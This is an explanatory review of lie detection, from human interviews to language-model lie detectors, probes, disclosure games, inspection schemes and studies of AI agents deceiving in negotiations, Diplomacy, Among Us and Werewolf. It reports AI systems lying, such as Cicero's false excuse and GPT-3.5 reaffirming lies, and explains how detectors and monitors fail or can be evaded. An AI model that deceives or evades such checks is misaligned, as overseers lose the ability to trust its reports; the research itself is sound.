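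Evasive answers were more useful than contradictions for detecting lies. Liars often said they didn't remember, and a rule that counted such replies was right 87% of the time. Giving the same evasive answer in both interviews counts as consistent, even though it suggests lying. When the researchers counted consistent answers as signs of honesty only if they had some content, accuracy rose to 94%.

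In the 2018 study, 475 students and 142 Spanish police officers read transcripts of these interviews and judged who was lying. The table shows how often they were right.

| What the readers used | Students | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of all answers | 65% | 60% |
| Consistency of answers to central questions | 74% | 72% |
| Their own judgement | 76% | 77% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
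| Consistency, with evasive answers counted as signs of lying | 88% | 93% |

Readers did worse when told to consider only how consistent all the answers were than when left to their own judgement. Without instructions, many of them noticed both contradictions and signs that a suspect didn't know the answer. The higher figures may not hold for new interviews, because the readers compared each score with a cutoff the researchers had calculated from the same 48 suspects.

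Asking unexpected questions doesn't always expose liars. Leins and colleagues found that liars became less consistent than truth-tellers when they had to switch between describing a room and drawing it. But in *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent*, Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues interviewed people three times about their plans and found liars about as consistent as truth-tellers, even on unexpected questions. Masip and colleagues point out that these questions were unexpected only in the first interview, and that the interviews followed one another almost immediately, leaving liars little time to forget.

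A well-prepared liar may not contradict itself but still struggle to answer. In *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024) had 30 people memorise a false identity and 30 others answer honestly. They looked for slow or wrong answers to unexpected questions, which a single interview can reveal.

### Agents that can reread their lies

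A language model bases its answers on the text in its context, which usually includes the conversation so far, so it can reread any earlier lie before answering. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) notes that deceiving someone over many turns requires a model to keep track of the false beliefs it has created. A full log of the conversation makes this much easier.

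Models already tended to stick to their lies in 2023. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model gave the right answer when asked normally. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time when they asked follow-up questions about them, though they had not prompted it to.

The researchers therefore built a detector that doesn't rely on contradictions. After a suspected lie, they ask the model up to 48 fixed yes/no questions that aren't about the lie itself, such as whether lying is ever wrong. Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so one answer can't affect another. They then estimate the probability that the model lied, using the replies and a statistical formula fitted to known lies and honest answers.

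The researchers trained the detector only on GPT-3.5 instructed to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models and on lies told to make a sale. Even nonsensical questions helped, and the researchers could not fully explain why. But the models tested are long out of date, and the detector needs to rewind the conversation, which B is unlikely to allow.

### Contradictions between copies

A questioner that can copy a conversation can also look for contradictions in an agent with a complete log. In *Lying to Win* (2026), a model chooses a secret object for a game of Twenty Questions. The researchers copy the conversation into several threads and ask about a different candidate in each. An honest model should say yes only in the thread that names its object. If the object is among the candidates but the model says no in every thread, at least one answer is false. In each thread, the model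 has the full conversation from before the split but can't see its answers in the other threads, so if it lies, it is in a similar position to Jehiel's forgetful suspect.

*Lying to Win* treats denial in every thread as deception, which assumes that the model had settled on an object before the threads split. If it hadn't recorded its choice, it might have chosen a different object in each thread, and the contradiction would then show a lack of commitment rather than a lie.

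Asking a question in a different format can also change a model's answers, much as asking human liars to draw a room can expose inconsistencies in their stories. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) compares censored models' answers in ordinary chat with what they write when given a text containing the question to continue. Lies appeared in 37.6% of DeepSeek-R1's chat responses and 5.6% of its continuations. For Qwen3.5-397B, the shares were 43.8% and 13.8%. The researchers could check the answers against known facts. A questioner without those facts would see that the answers conflicted but not know which to believe.

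### Contradictions without lies

Agents can contradict themselves without trying to deceive anyone. *PICon* (2026) uses one language model to interrogate others that are playing fictional people. If an agent says it has a job, the interrogator asks for the company, the job title, the manager's name, the office and the route to work. An agent whose instructions don't cover these details may have to make them up, so any contradictions may show only that its role was poorly specified.

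*Cross-Examiner* (2025) uses follow-up questions to look for contradictions between models' explanations and their behavior. A model may sincerely give a reason that doesn't match its answer to the next question. So if B is a language model, A could find a mismatch between B's excuse and its later answers even if B wasn't trying to mislead.

Missing records cause contradictions too. In Shi and colleagues' repeated games, each agent carried forward only a trust score and a short note about each of the others. An agent asked in the eighth round why it broke a promise in the third would have had to guess. If a company runs several instances of the same model, they might also give A different times for the same outage because each has seen only part of the equipment log.

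### Signs other than contradictions

Evasion may help reveal deception in AI agents as well as in people. In *RogueAI* (2026), human players questioned a truthful and a deceptive agent in Italian. Across 415 completed sessions, the deceptive agent gave shorter answers, hedged more and asked the player about three times as many questions per turn (0.36 against 0.12). But the statistical tests treated answers from the same session as independent, so they probably overstate how certain these differences are. The deceptive agent had permission to lie, and an agent with its own reasons to lie might behave differently.

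Other detectors, called probes, use a model's internal states to classify its output as honest or dishonest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, although a simple new one did better overall. Probes also require access to internal states, which A wouldn't normally have if B belonged to another company.

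### What a contradiction is worth

Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that one of B's excuses is false. In Masip and colleagues' original experiment, the rule based on consistency flagged 67% of liars and 29% of truth-tellers. If B's answers failed a test with the same error rates, the odds of a lie would rise by a factor of 2.3, bringing the probability to 37%. If they passed, the probability would fall to about 10%. In ordinary repeated interviews, where liars are about as consistent as truth-tellers, neither result should change A's estimate much.

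The result for an AI agent depends on which records an honest agent and a liar can consult. An honest agent needs the equipment log, and a liar needs the log of what it said before. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent contradicts itself 1% of the time with the record it needs and 30% of the time without it. A's suspicion would then change from 20% as follows.

| Who has the records it needs? | After a contradiction | After consistent answers |
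|---|---|---|
| Only the honest agent | 88% | 15% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |
| Only the liar | 1% | 26% |

In the last row, a contradiction is evidence of honesty. The same would be true of people if liars repeated a prepared story while honest people relied on imperfect memories. Even in the first row, consistent answers are only weak evidence that B is honest, because most liars don't contradict themselves either. A can make its questions more useful by letting B check the equipment log before answering and by asking for details that B is unlikely to have prepared. If B runs several instances that don't share their conversations, A can also question them separately.

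## What does disclosure of evidence add to talk?

An agent that can check its equipment log before answering a question can usually also share the log. If the manufacturer signs the log and B can't alter it, A no longer has to rely on B's word about the outage. A can also learn from B's failure to produce a log, and how much A learns depends on how often an honest supplier would have one.

### Why silence becomes incriminating

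Suppose a seller's goods have quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The seller has a certificate that proves the quality, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would pay the average, 2.5. Quality-4 sellers would do better by showing theirs and earning 4. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3, and would pay only 2. Quality-3 sellers would then show theirs too, which would lower the price for silent sellers to 1.5, so quality-2 sellers would do the same. Only quality-1 sellers stay silent, and buyers pay them 1, the same as if they had shown a certificate.

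This is the *unravelling* argument, which Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. It relies on buyers knowing that every seller has a certificate. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that it can also fail if buyers have only a few possible responses. Suppose the price is fixed at 2 and a buyer can only accept or refuse. If nobody shows a certificate, the expected quality is 2.5 and the buyer accepts. Good sellers then gain nothing by proving their quality, and quality-1 sellers make sales they would lose if buyers knew the truth. A is in a similar position if it can only keep B or replace it. A bad supplier can stay silent and be kept, as long as the average silent supplier is worth keeping.

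A small disclosure cost doesn't necessarily stop the unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) explains that the cost has to be large enough to leave some senders worse off disclosing than if everyone assumed the worst about them. If showing a certificate costs 0.4, a quality-2 seller keeps 1.6, which is more than the 1 it would get if buyers assumed the worst. If it costs 1.2, the seller would keep only 0.8, so it stays silent and buyers pay silent sellers 1.5.

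### When honest agents have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered senders who may have nothing to show and can't prove that they have nothing. Suppose half of the sellers at each quality level never received a certificate. Sellers of quality 3 or 4 who have one still show it. But the silent sellers now include some of quality 3 and 4, so buyers pay silent sellers about 2.17. A quality-2 seller with a certificate would get only 2 by showing it, so it pretends not to have one, and the unravelling stops there. Sellers of quality 3 or 4 without certificates are underpaid because buyers can't tell them from sellers who are hiding something.

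In the delivery example, suppose half of missed deliveries are due to real outages and half to cheating, and 70% of outages leave a log. B shows a log whenever it has one that supports its excuse. Of 100 missed deliveries, 35 come with a log, 15 are due to real outages without a log, and 50 are due to cheating. The probability that a missed delivery without a log is due to cheating is therefore 50/65, or about 77%. If A treats every missing log as proof of cheating, it will wrongly accuse B in 30% of real outages.

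The strength of the evidence depends on how reliably outages leave a log and on how suspicious A was beforehand. The last column below assumes A starts with a 1/6 chance that the excuse is false, as it did after one excuse in the original example.

| Outages that leave a log | Real outages that look suspicious | Chance of cheating without a log, if it was 1/2 before | If it was 1/6 before |
|---|---|---|---|
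| 50% | 50% | 67% | 29% |
| 70% | 30% | 77% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% | 67% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 95% |

Better record-keeping helps A by protecting more of the honest suppliers and by making a missing log more incriminating. But a supplier that plans to cheat would prefer equipment that often fails to record. If B chooses the equipment, A should agree on a recording standard with B before any deliveries go missing.

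Most real messages mix claims the receiver can check with claims it can't. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models exchange such messages about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. The receiver could use a limited budget to check some claims, and then had to estimate all the facts, including any the sender had left out. Senders incurred a penalty if a fully reliable check contradicted something they had stated, which made omitting bad news safer than lying about it. Senders shifted between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out as the researchers changed what could be checked.

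In one insurance case, the sender reported a lab test but omitted the patient's risk factors. The receiver noticed the gap, but wrongly took it as a sign of severe complaints and assessed the claim too favourably. A receiver can learn from an omission only if it knows what senders in that position usually leave out. Models that did well as senders in these games often did poorly as receivers.

### Detectors that are sometimes wrong

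A genuine log settles whether there was an outage, but other evidence may only make a false claim somewhat less likely to pass. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models such evidence as an imperfect detector. The sender knows which of two claims is true and states one of them. The detector raises an alarm with probability β if the statement is false (the detection power) and α if it is true (the false alarm rate). If α and β are equal, the alarm carries no information and the game is ordinary cheap talk. If β is 1 and α is 0, the receiver always learns the truth, as with verifiable disclosure. Between these extremes, how much an alarm should increase A's suspicion depends on how often B's excuses are false to begin with, as it did when A looked for contradictions.

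Pawlick and colleagues find that detectors designed to catch as many lies as possible lead to more honest statements than detectors designed to avoid false alarms. The receiver does best when the detector misses lies as often as it flags true statements. In some of their numerical examples, a more accurate detector benefits the deceptive sender.

These results come from a game in which the sender always wants the receiver to be wrong. This suits their application to network defence, where a defender wants attackers to mistake real computers for decoys and vice versa. It suits B less well, because an honest supplier wants A to believe the truth. A should therefore be cautious about using these rankings to choose a detector.

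### When better detection makes agents more honest

Better detection can lead to more lying if a failed lie carries no extra penalty. Ederer and Min (2022) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, where the sender commits in advance to how often it will lie and the receiver knows that rate. Suppose again that half of B's missed deliveries are due to cheating, and that A accepts an excuse only if it is at least 75% likely to be true. When B has cheated, it can either invent an outage or confess. B does best to lie as often as it can without pushing the share of true excuses below 75%.

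With no detector, B can give a false excuse for one-third of its cheating. If a detector catches a third of all lies and never flags a true excuse, B can give a false excuse for half of its cheating, because A no longer believes the lies that are caught. If the detector catches two-thirds, B can lie every time it cheats. In all three cases, A accepts an excuse for two-thirds of the missed deliveries, and exactly 75% of the excuses it accepts are true. The detector starts to hurt B only when it catches more than two-thirds of lies. When it catches 90%, A accepts an excuse for 55% of missed deliveries.

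B can lie more often because A treats a detected lie no worse than a confession. If A punished detected lies more severely, the same detector could make B more honest. Suppose B gains 1 when A accepts a false excuse, and a detected lie costs B an amount L more than confessing. If the detector catches a third of lies, B expects to gain 2/3 and lose L/3 by lying, so B does better by confessing when L is greater than 2. If the detector also flagged true excuses, A would punish honest suppliers just as severely, which limits how severe A can make the punishment.

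Detection also affects which lies people tell. In *Communication with Detectable Deceit*, Dziuda and Salas (2018) study senders who all want the receiver to think as well of them as possible. Those with the worst news falsely claim to have very good news, while those with middling news tell the truth. Jehiel's forgetful suspects behave similarly, and in both models the receiver should doubt the best claims most.

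Balbuzanov (2019) proves in *Lies and Consequences* that even a weak detector may be enough for complete honesty if the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree. When senders have to make precise statements, however, complete honesty is possible only at intermediate detection rates. If detection is nearly certain, some senders would lie in order to be caught, because what the receiver concludes from a detected lie may suit them better than the truth. Allowing vague statements removes this problem.

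### Occasional checks

If inspecting B's equipment is expensive, A can inspect it after only some of B's excuses. Let q be the chance of an inspection, g what B gains from a false excuse and L what B loses if A catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if

q × L > g.

In a repeated game, L is often the profit B would have earned from the rest of the relationship. Suppose B earns 20 a round from supplying A and can gain 100 by selling one delivery elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rest of the relationship is worth 20 × 0.99/0.01 = 1,980, so A must inspect just over 5% of excuses. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth only 180, and A must inspect 56%.

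But if the threat of inspection works, B never cheats and A has no reason to keep paying for inspections. Once B realises this, the threat stops working. If an inspection costs 1 and catching a false excuse saves A 20, A will inspect willingly only if at least 5% of excuses are false. To deter cheating completely, A has to commit to inspections in advance, for example by prepaying an outside auditor to inspect a random sample.

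Checks can speed up the sequential test even when they can't settle an individual case. Suppose 70% of real outages leave a log and A can ask to see it. An honest B fails to produce a log for 30% of its claims, while a B that invents half of its outages fails for 65%. The table shows how many rounds A needs, on average, before the record is 100 times as likely if B is cheating as if B is honest.

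| How B cheats | Counting claims only | Also checking one claim in ten | Also checking every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims outages in 20% of rounds, half of them false | 104 | 93 | 48 |
| Claims outages in 12% of rounds, a sixth of them false | 2,190 | 1,865 | 799 |
| Claims outages in 10% of rounds, half of them false | Never | 1,771 | 177 |

In the last row, the supplier, B, has better equipment than A thinks and invents just enough outages to look normal. A cannot detect this by counting B's claims, but asking for logs exposes it in fewer than 200 rounds. If A checks only one claim in ten, evidence accumulates slowly and A loses most of this benefit, though the checks may still deter B.

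*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies random checks to language-model agents that explain their decisions to one another. The agents give their reasoning in a form that others can partly verify, and random audits check some of it. The study tests whether this makes the explanations credible enough for agents to coordinate on them.

### Penalising reports that change

A can also use an occasional check to catch a liar through its earlier reports. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) studies customers with solar panels, who should pay for the electricity grid according to their total consumption. The utility's meter shows only their consumption minus their solar power, so customers must report their totals. A customer can report any amount at least as large as the meter reading, and pays more for a higher report.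 The utility also charges a penalty of r for every unit by which the report differs from the previous one.

In the simplest version, consumption is always D. In each round, the meter shows D with probability p and zero otherwise. A customer who starts by reporting zero saves D per round until the meter exposes the true figure. The customer then has to report D and pay a penalty of rD for the change. Over T rounds, lying until exposed saves an expected D × (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p if the first reading is zero. The chance of exposure in the remaining rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹. Honesty is therefore the best policy when

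r ≥ (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / (p × (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹)).

If the meter shows the true figure 10% of the time, r must be at least 19 in a two-round game, 10.6 in a ten-round game and almost exactly 10 in a 100-round game. A liar is less likely to escape exposure in a longer game, so a smaller penalty is enough. In a long game, the formula reduces to the basic condition for occasional checks, which is that r must exceed 1/p.

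A smaller penalty can have a perverse effect. With ten rounds and r below 1, the customer does best to report zero whenever the meter allows it. With r between about 3.9 and 10.6, the customer lies until the first exposure and is honest from then on. The customer doesn't confess voluntarily in either case, because the penalty discourages switching from a lie to the truth.

The mechanism works because the true figure stays constant, so honest customers never have to change their reports. The researchers suggest that this is roughly true of industrial electricity use. It isn't true of B's outages, so A would penalise an honest supplier every time its equipment failed or recovered. If the meter shows varying fractions of the true figure, rather than all or none of it, no finite penalty guarantees complete honesty, although a large enough one can keep reports close to the truth.

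### Secretly testing the inspector

A may hire C to inspect B's equipment but be unable to observe C's effort. If B never cheats, C can skip the inspections, report that all is well, and always be right. Once B learns that C isn't inspecting, it can cheat safely.

Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes testing the monitor by secretly arranging something for it to find. For example, A could ask B to claim a false outage in one round out of 50, without telling C, and pay C a bonus for exposing it. If each inspection costs C 1 unit, the bonus has to be more than 50 units to make regular inspections worthwhile. A can judge C's report because it arranged the test and knows the answer. This lets A rely on a single observer, whereas Ben-Porath and Kahneman's method compares reports from two.

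The drawback is that A must occasionally request a missed delivery or false claim. A can get close to full cooperation by making these tests rare, but it then has to offer a larger bonus. The tests also have to look like real cheating to C, and B has to keep them secret. If B tips C off in return for part of the bonus, C can pass every test without inspecting anything.

### What disclosure costs AI negotiators

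Disclosure is riskier in a negotiation, where the other side can often exploit the private information, such as the most a buyer would pay. Recent studies of AI negotiators use "disclosure" for several things, from an unsupported remark to accurate figures that experimenters put in a model's prompt.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much an unsupported remark could worsen a negotiated deal. Language models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client who had set a limit on what to accept. When an agent revealed the limit, it gave no proof, but a scripted counterparty always believed it, offered exactly that amount and refused to move. Liu scored each deal from 0, for one at the client's limit, to 1, for the best result a faithful agent could achieve. A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but its average fell to 0.00 when Liu added one sentence revealing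 the limit.

Liu also added such a sentence to the messages of two small language models. When a model reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and hadn't already revealed the limit itself, the disclosure left it 0.30 or 0.32 worse off. Across 17 models, agents revealed the limit on their own in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

Supporting documents had the opposite effect. The script treated them as genuine evidence and became willing to concede more when, for instance, an agent shared a receipt that met the counterparty's refund policy. Revealing the limit hurt the client but evidence for a claim helped, so the results don't imply that agents should share less in general.

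The size of these losses depends on the script, which Liu describes as harsher than current language models. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that models often failed to exploit a limit they knew. Pairs of agents bargained over household goods such as rice and soap, and in some trials the experimenters told one side the other's true limit. With all five models, the uninformed side captured most of the gains, between 58% and 70% as buyer and between 62% and 68% as seller, although theory predicts that the informed side should do so.

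The other side couldn't check the agents' claims about their own limits. A language model that knew the truth scored the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Their misleading claims didn't win them better deals. However, training agents to maximise profit made them better at bargaining and less honest.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied supply contracts in which only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. A buyer with high demand could gain by pretending it was low. Buyers could talk about their demand but not prove it. On average, those with high demand told the truth about it in 48% of their messages, avoided the subject in 48% and lied in 4%. Another language model assigned these labels. It also labelled mismatches between public messages and private reasoning, but Liang and Xu treat those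 labels as exploratory.

These rates don't show how much buyers lost by being honest. Liang and Xu also ran the negotiations without any messages, which raised the buyers' average share of the gains only from 53.5% to 54.8%. The buyers' share rose from 42% to 51% when both sides used GPT-5-mini, but several other models showed no detectable change. Removing all messages changes much more than withholding one fact, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. Even without messages, buyers may have revealed their demand through their offers. When buyers with high demand made the first offer, they asked for 78 units on average, compared with 42 for buyers with low demand.

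In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters disclosed true information about the other agents' values in the prompts, so the agents did not make these disclosures or have to prove them. In one game, two agents traded resources that they valued differently. Giving each the other's exact values, instead of only a ranking, reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%.

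In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, giving agents exact information about what others could afford reduced total gains from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. The agents used this information to demand better prices, and many profitable trades fell through. These are losses for the whole group, so they don't show how much any one agent would lose by revealing its own values.

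B could have similar reasons not to share its log. The log might show how much spare capacity B has, which A could use to demand a lower price. An honest B might keep the log private even when it confirms the outage, so a missing log is weaker evidence of cheating than the calculations above suggest. A could ask for proof of Monday's outage alone, or let an auditor read the log and report only whether the equipment was down. Erdogan and colleagues describe a similar role for a mediator, who could use exact information to construct an agreement without passing that information on to the negotiators.

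## How well are lies detected in long games of negotiation and accusation?

If B won't share its log and no auditor can read it, A has to judge B's messages by their content and by what B stands to gain. Researchers have studied how well people and machines do this in games where players talk freely and often have reason to lie. Lies are easier to study in a game than in business, because the rules set each player's goal and researchers can ask players to label their own lies.

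### Why Diplomacy is a good test

Diplomacy is the war game in which Kramár and colleagues had agents trade structured deals. Each of the seven players controls a European power and wins by capturing 18 of the board's 34 supply centres. The powers start fairly evenly matched, so players need allies. But only one player can win, so alliances eventually end.

Players reveal their orders simultaneously, so a player who promises support can break the promise before the partner can react. Because they talk in private, other players can't contradict a story they haven't heard. The same players then negotiate again, knowing who kept their promises.

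Players' orders can't show whether every message is a lie, because players also talk about alliances, other players and plans for later turns. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) therefore asked senders to mark each message as true or a lie, and receivers to mark whether they believed it. In 12 games, the players sent 17,289 messages and marked 842 of them (4.9%) as lies.

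Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, later sorted these lies by keyword. They classed 286 as lies about moves and only 27 as false excuses, the kind of lie B tells about its outages. More than half fell into a miscellaneous category, so the keywords may have missed some excuses.

According to the abstract of *It Takes Two to Lie*, a model that used the conversation and the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as the players did. Neither did very well. In a later comparison on 1,000 messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues list this model as catching 17% of lies, with 26% of its accusations correct, but their text gives the second figure as 10%.

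### Suspicion that misses the lies

Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta introduced in 2022, combines a language model with strategic planning. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero controlled the remaining powers. The players knew a program was taking part. They labelled the messages they sent and received, much as in the 2020 study.

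The players were poor at spotting one another's lies. They sent 2,276 messages to other people and marked 45 of them as lies. The receivers suspected 162 messages, but the senders had marked only five of these as lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have found about three lies on average, so the receivers' small advantage could easily be luck.

Human players suspected Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, of lying about twice as often as they suspected one another (14.4% of messages against 7.1%). But a program that compared promised orders with actual ones found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. These rates are rough, because only about half of the breaches the program found were real.

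Most players could tell which powers Cicero was controlling by the end of a game, so they may have distrusted it because it was a program. Some of their suspicions may also have been right, since the breach counter couldn't detect lies about alliances or past events. By their own labels, people also lied more to Cicero, in about 5.3% of their messages to it compared with 2.0% of their messages to one another.

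Cicero kept most of its commitments but still deceived other players. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend the area. They also report that after an outage took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it explained its absence to another player by writing, "I am on the phone with my gf." Comparing Cicero's messages with its orders would not have exposed this false excuse.

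### Testing whether an offer is too good to be true

Players discover a broken promise only after the damage is done. In one game, Italy falsely told France that it would move an army to Munich. France believed it and lost Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) built a detector, CTRL-D, to warn players about such offers before they act.

CTRL-D first translates a message into orders. It extracts what the sender wants the receiver to do, r̂, and what the sender promises to do in return, ŝ. It then uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player is likely to do after a given set of moves. Let r be what the receiver would otherwise do and s what the sender might do instead of keeping its promise. Let V_R(r, s) and V_S(r, s) be the estimated future rewards of the receiver and the sender. CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

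Bait = V_R(r̂, ŝ) − V_R(r, ŝ)

Switch = V_R(r̂, ŝ) − V_R(r̂, s)

Edge = V_S(r̂, s) − V_S(r, s)

Bait is what the receiver gains by accepting an honest offer, and Switch is what it loses if it accepts and the sender breaks the deal. Edge is how much better a treacherous sender does when the receiver goes along with the request.

Suppose the receiver expects 30 points if both sides keep the deal, 22 if it ignores the request while the sender does as promised, and 10 if it complies and the sender betrays it. Bait is 8 and Switch is 20. If a sender planning betrayal expects 35 points when the receiver complies and 27 when it doesn't, Edge is also 8. The offer is attractive, but accepting it is risky and would help a sender that planned to cheat.

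None of the three quantities compares what the sender gains by breaking the deal with what it gains by keeping it. That comparison determined whether Susan had a reason to keep her promise to work hard. An honest ally's offer can also score highly on all three, because valuable cooperation often leaves a partner vulnerable to betrayal.

To flag offers, CTRL-D therefore combines these values with a numerical representation of the message's wording, produced by the language model BERT, and passes everything to a small neural network. The network was trained on messages from the 2020 games that the senders had marked as true or false.

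They tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, including 80 lies. For comparison, they asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether each message was deceptive, based on the message, the state of the board and the orders Cicero expected the sender to give. The counts below follow from the paper's figures.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | CTRL-D |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged, out of 80 | 43 | 19 |
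| True messages flagged, out of 920 | 412 | 1 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 9.5% | 95% |
| Recall (share of lies flagged) | 54% | 24% |

The paper gives a slightly higher recall of 55.1% for Llama. Llama often treated any difference between a proposal and Cicero's expected orders as a sign of deception, although a player usually has many reasonable moves. A second version flagged a message only if at least half of the proposed orders differed from the expected ones. It had a precision of 14.7% and caught 6.5% of lies.

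The researchers aimed for high recall, so that players would at least get a warning about possible lies, but CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. CTRL-D checks offers, but many lies aren't offers, and 41 of the missed lies were in messages with no proposal that it could translate into orders. When the researchers corrected the translations of the other 20 by hand, recall rose only to 30%.

Its one false alarm was a message in which Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. An estimate of how tempting betrayal is can't show whether a particular player will give in.

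CTRL-D did less well on a much larger collection of games from Meta. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers who compared the senders' promises with their orders agreed with 73% of the flags. The reviewers were looking for broken promises, so they may have counted some changes of mind as lies and missed lies about other matters.

### When most accusations are false

Llama's poor precision was partly due to how rare lies are in Diplomacy. Even a much better detector would have trouble with them. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of lies and 90% of true messages. In the 12 games from 2020, it would catch about 758 of the 842 lies. But it would also flag 10% of the 16,447 true messages, or about 1,645. The probability that a flagged message is a lie would be

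758 / (758 + 1,645) ≈ 0.32.

A detector that correctly classifies 90% of lies and 90% of true messages would therefore be wrong in about two-thirds of its accusations. To be right in at least half of them while still catching 90% of lies, it could wrongly flag no more than about 4.6% of true messages.

This problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. A detector that flagged none of the 1,000 sampled messages as lies would be 92% accurate while missing every lie. CTRL-D was 93.8% accurate, which seems only slightly better, even though it found 19 lies with one false alarm.

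The next table shows how precision falls as lies become rarer, if the detectors' error rates stay the same.

| Share of messages that are lies | Llama 3.1 8B | 90% right on both kinds | CTRL-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (the test sample) | 9.5% | 44% | 95% |
| 4.9% (all 12 games) | 5.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 2% (between people in the 2024 games) | 2.4% | 16% | 82% |

CTRL-D's figures depend on a false alarm rate estimated from one mistake in 920 messages. If the actual rate were 0.6%, which is still compatible with that result, its precision over all 12 games would be about 67%. The results on Meta's games suggest a rate of roughly 0.4%, assuming about 5% of the messages there were lies.

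Adding up flags over many messages can compensate for a low base rate of lies, as counting excuses did in the delivery example. Suppose A accuses a partner once its record of flags is 100 times as likely to have come from a player that lies in 5% of its messages as from one that never lies. If the detector's errors are independent, A needs about 230 messages on average to accuse such a liar with CTRL-D's error rates from the first test. With Llama's error rates, A needs more than 110,000, because Llama would flag 45.2% of the liar's messages and 44.8% of the honest player's. In the 2020 games, a player sent about 206 messages per game.

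### Vague talk in Among Us

Detectors that look for false statements find little when a deceiver avoids making any. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 text-based games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2. In each game, most agents played crewmates, who complete tasks on a map, and one to three played impostors, who secretly kill crewmates. When an agent found a body or called a meeting, the survivors talked for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject.

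The researchers used Google's Gemini to sort 34,882 statements by *speech act*, the philosophical term for what a speaker does by saying something. A *directive* tries to get others to do something, as in "Let's all check Electrical next." A *representative* asserts that something is true, a *commissive* commits the speaker to a future action, and an *expressive* conveys a feeling. Gemini labelled about 98% of statements as directives. Impostors and crewmates both rarely used representatives, but impostors used them more often (1.7% against 0.5%).

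A directive can't be true or false, so A couldn't check it against anybody's actions. But the 98% figure looks doubtful. Gemini labelled the statements in three separate runs and gave the same label every time for only 40.9% of them. If it had labelled 98% of statements as directives in each run, at least 94% would have received that label in all three.

Gemini's labels for types of deception were more stable, with 87% of statements getting the same label each time. It classified 91.2% of deceptive statements as *equivocation*, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads. It classified 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealing relevant facts. The rest had no label or could not be classified.

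The paper's example of equivocation is a player who says they were near Storage but "didn't really see what happened." An impostor might say this to hide a murder, but a crewmate who saw nothing would say it too. The printed coding scheme has no category for honest uncertainty, so the study may count some honest statements as deception.

Neither the mix of deceptive statements nor the number of each type predicted which side won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. Longer games could also produce this pattern, since they allow more meetings and ejections. Crews won more often when they ejected more players, but talking more made little difference.

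### Finding liars or accusing everyone?

Lies were rare in the Diplomacy games. In a game where most statements are deceptive, accusations can look accurate even if the accuser cannot detect lies. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language models played Werewolf in groups of eight. Two werewolves secretly kill other players, four villagers try to identify the werewolves, a Seer can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor can protect one player. After every statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether they thought it was.

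*WOLF* reports that 71–73% of the players' accusations were correct and that their overall accuracy was 52%. Speakers reported that about 70% of their own statements were deceptive, so random accusations would also have been correct about 70% of the time. The 71–73% figure is therefore no evidence that players could tell deceptive statements from honest ones.

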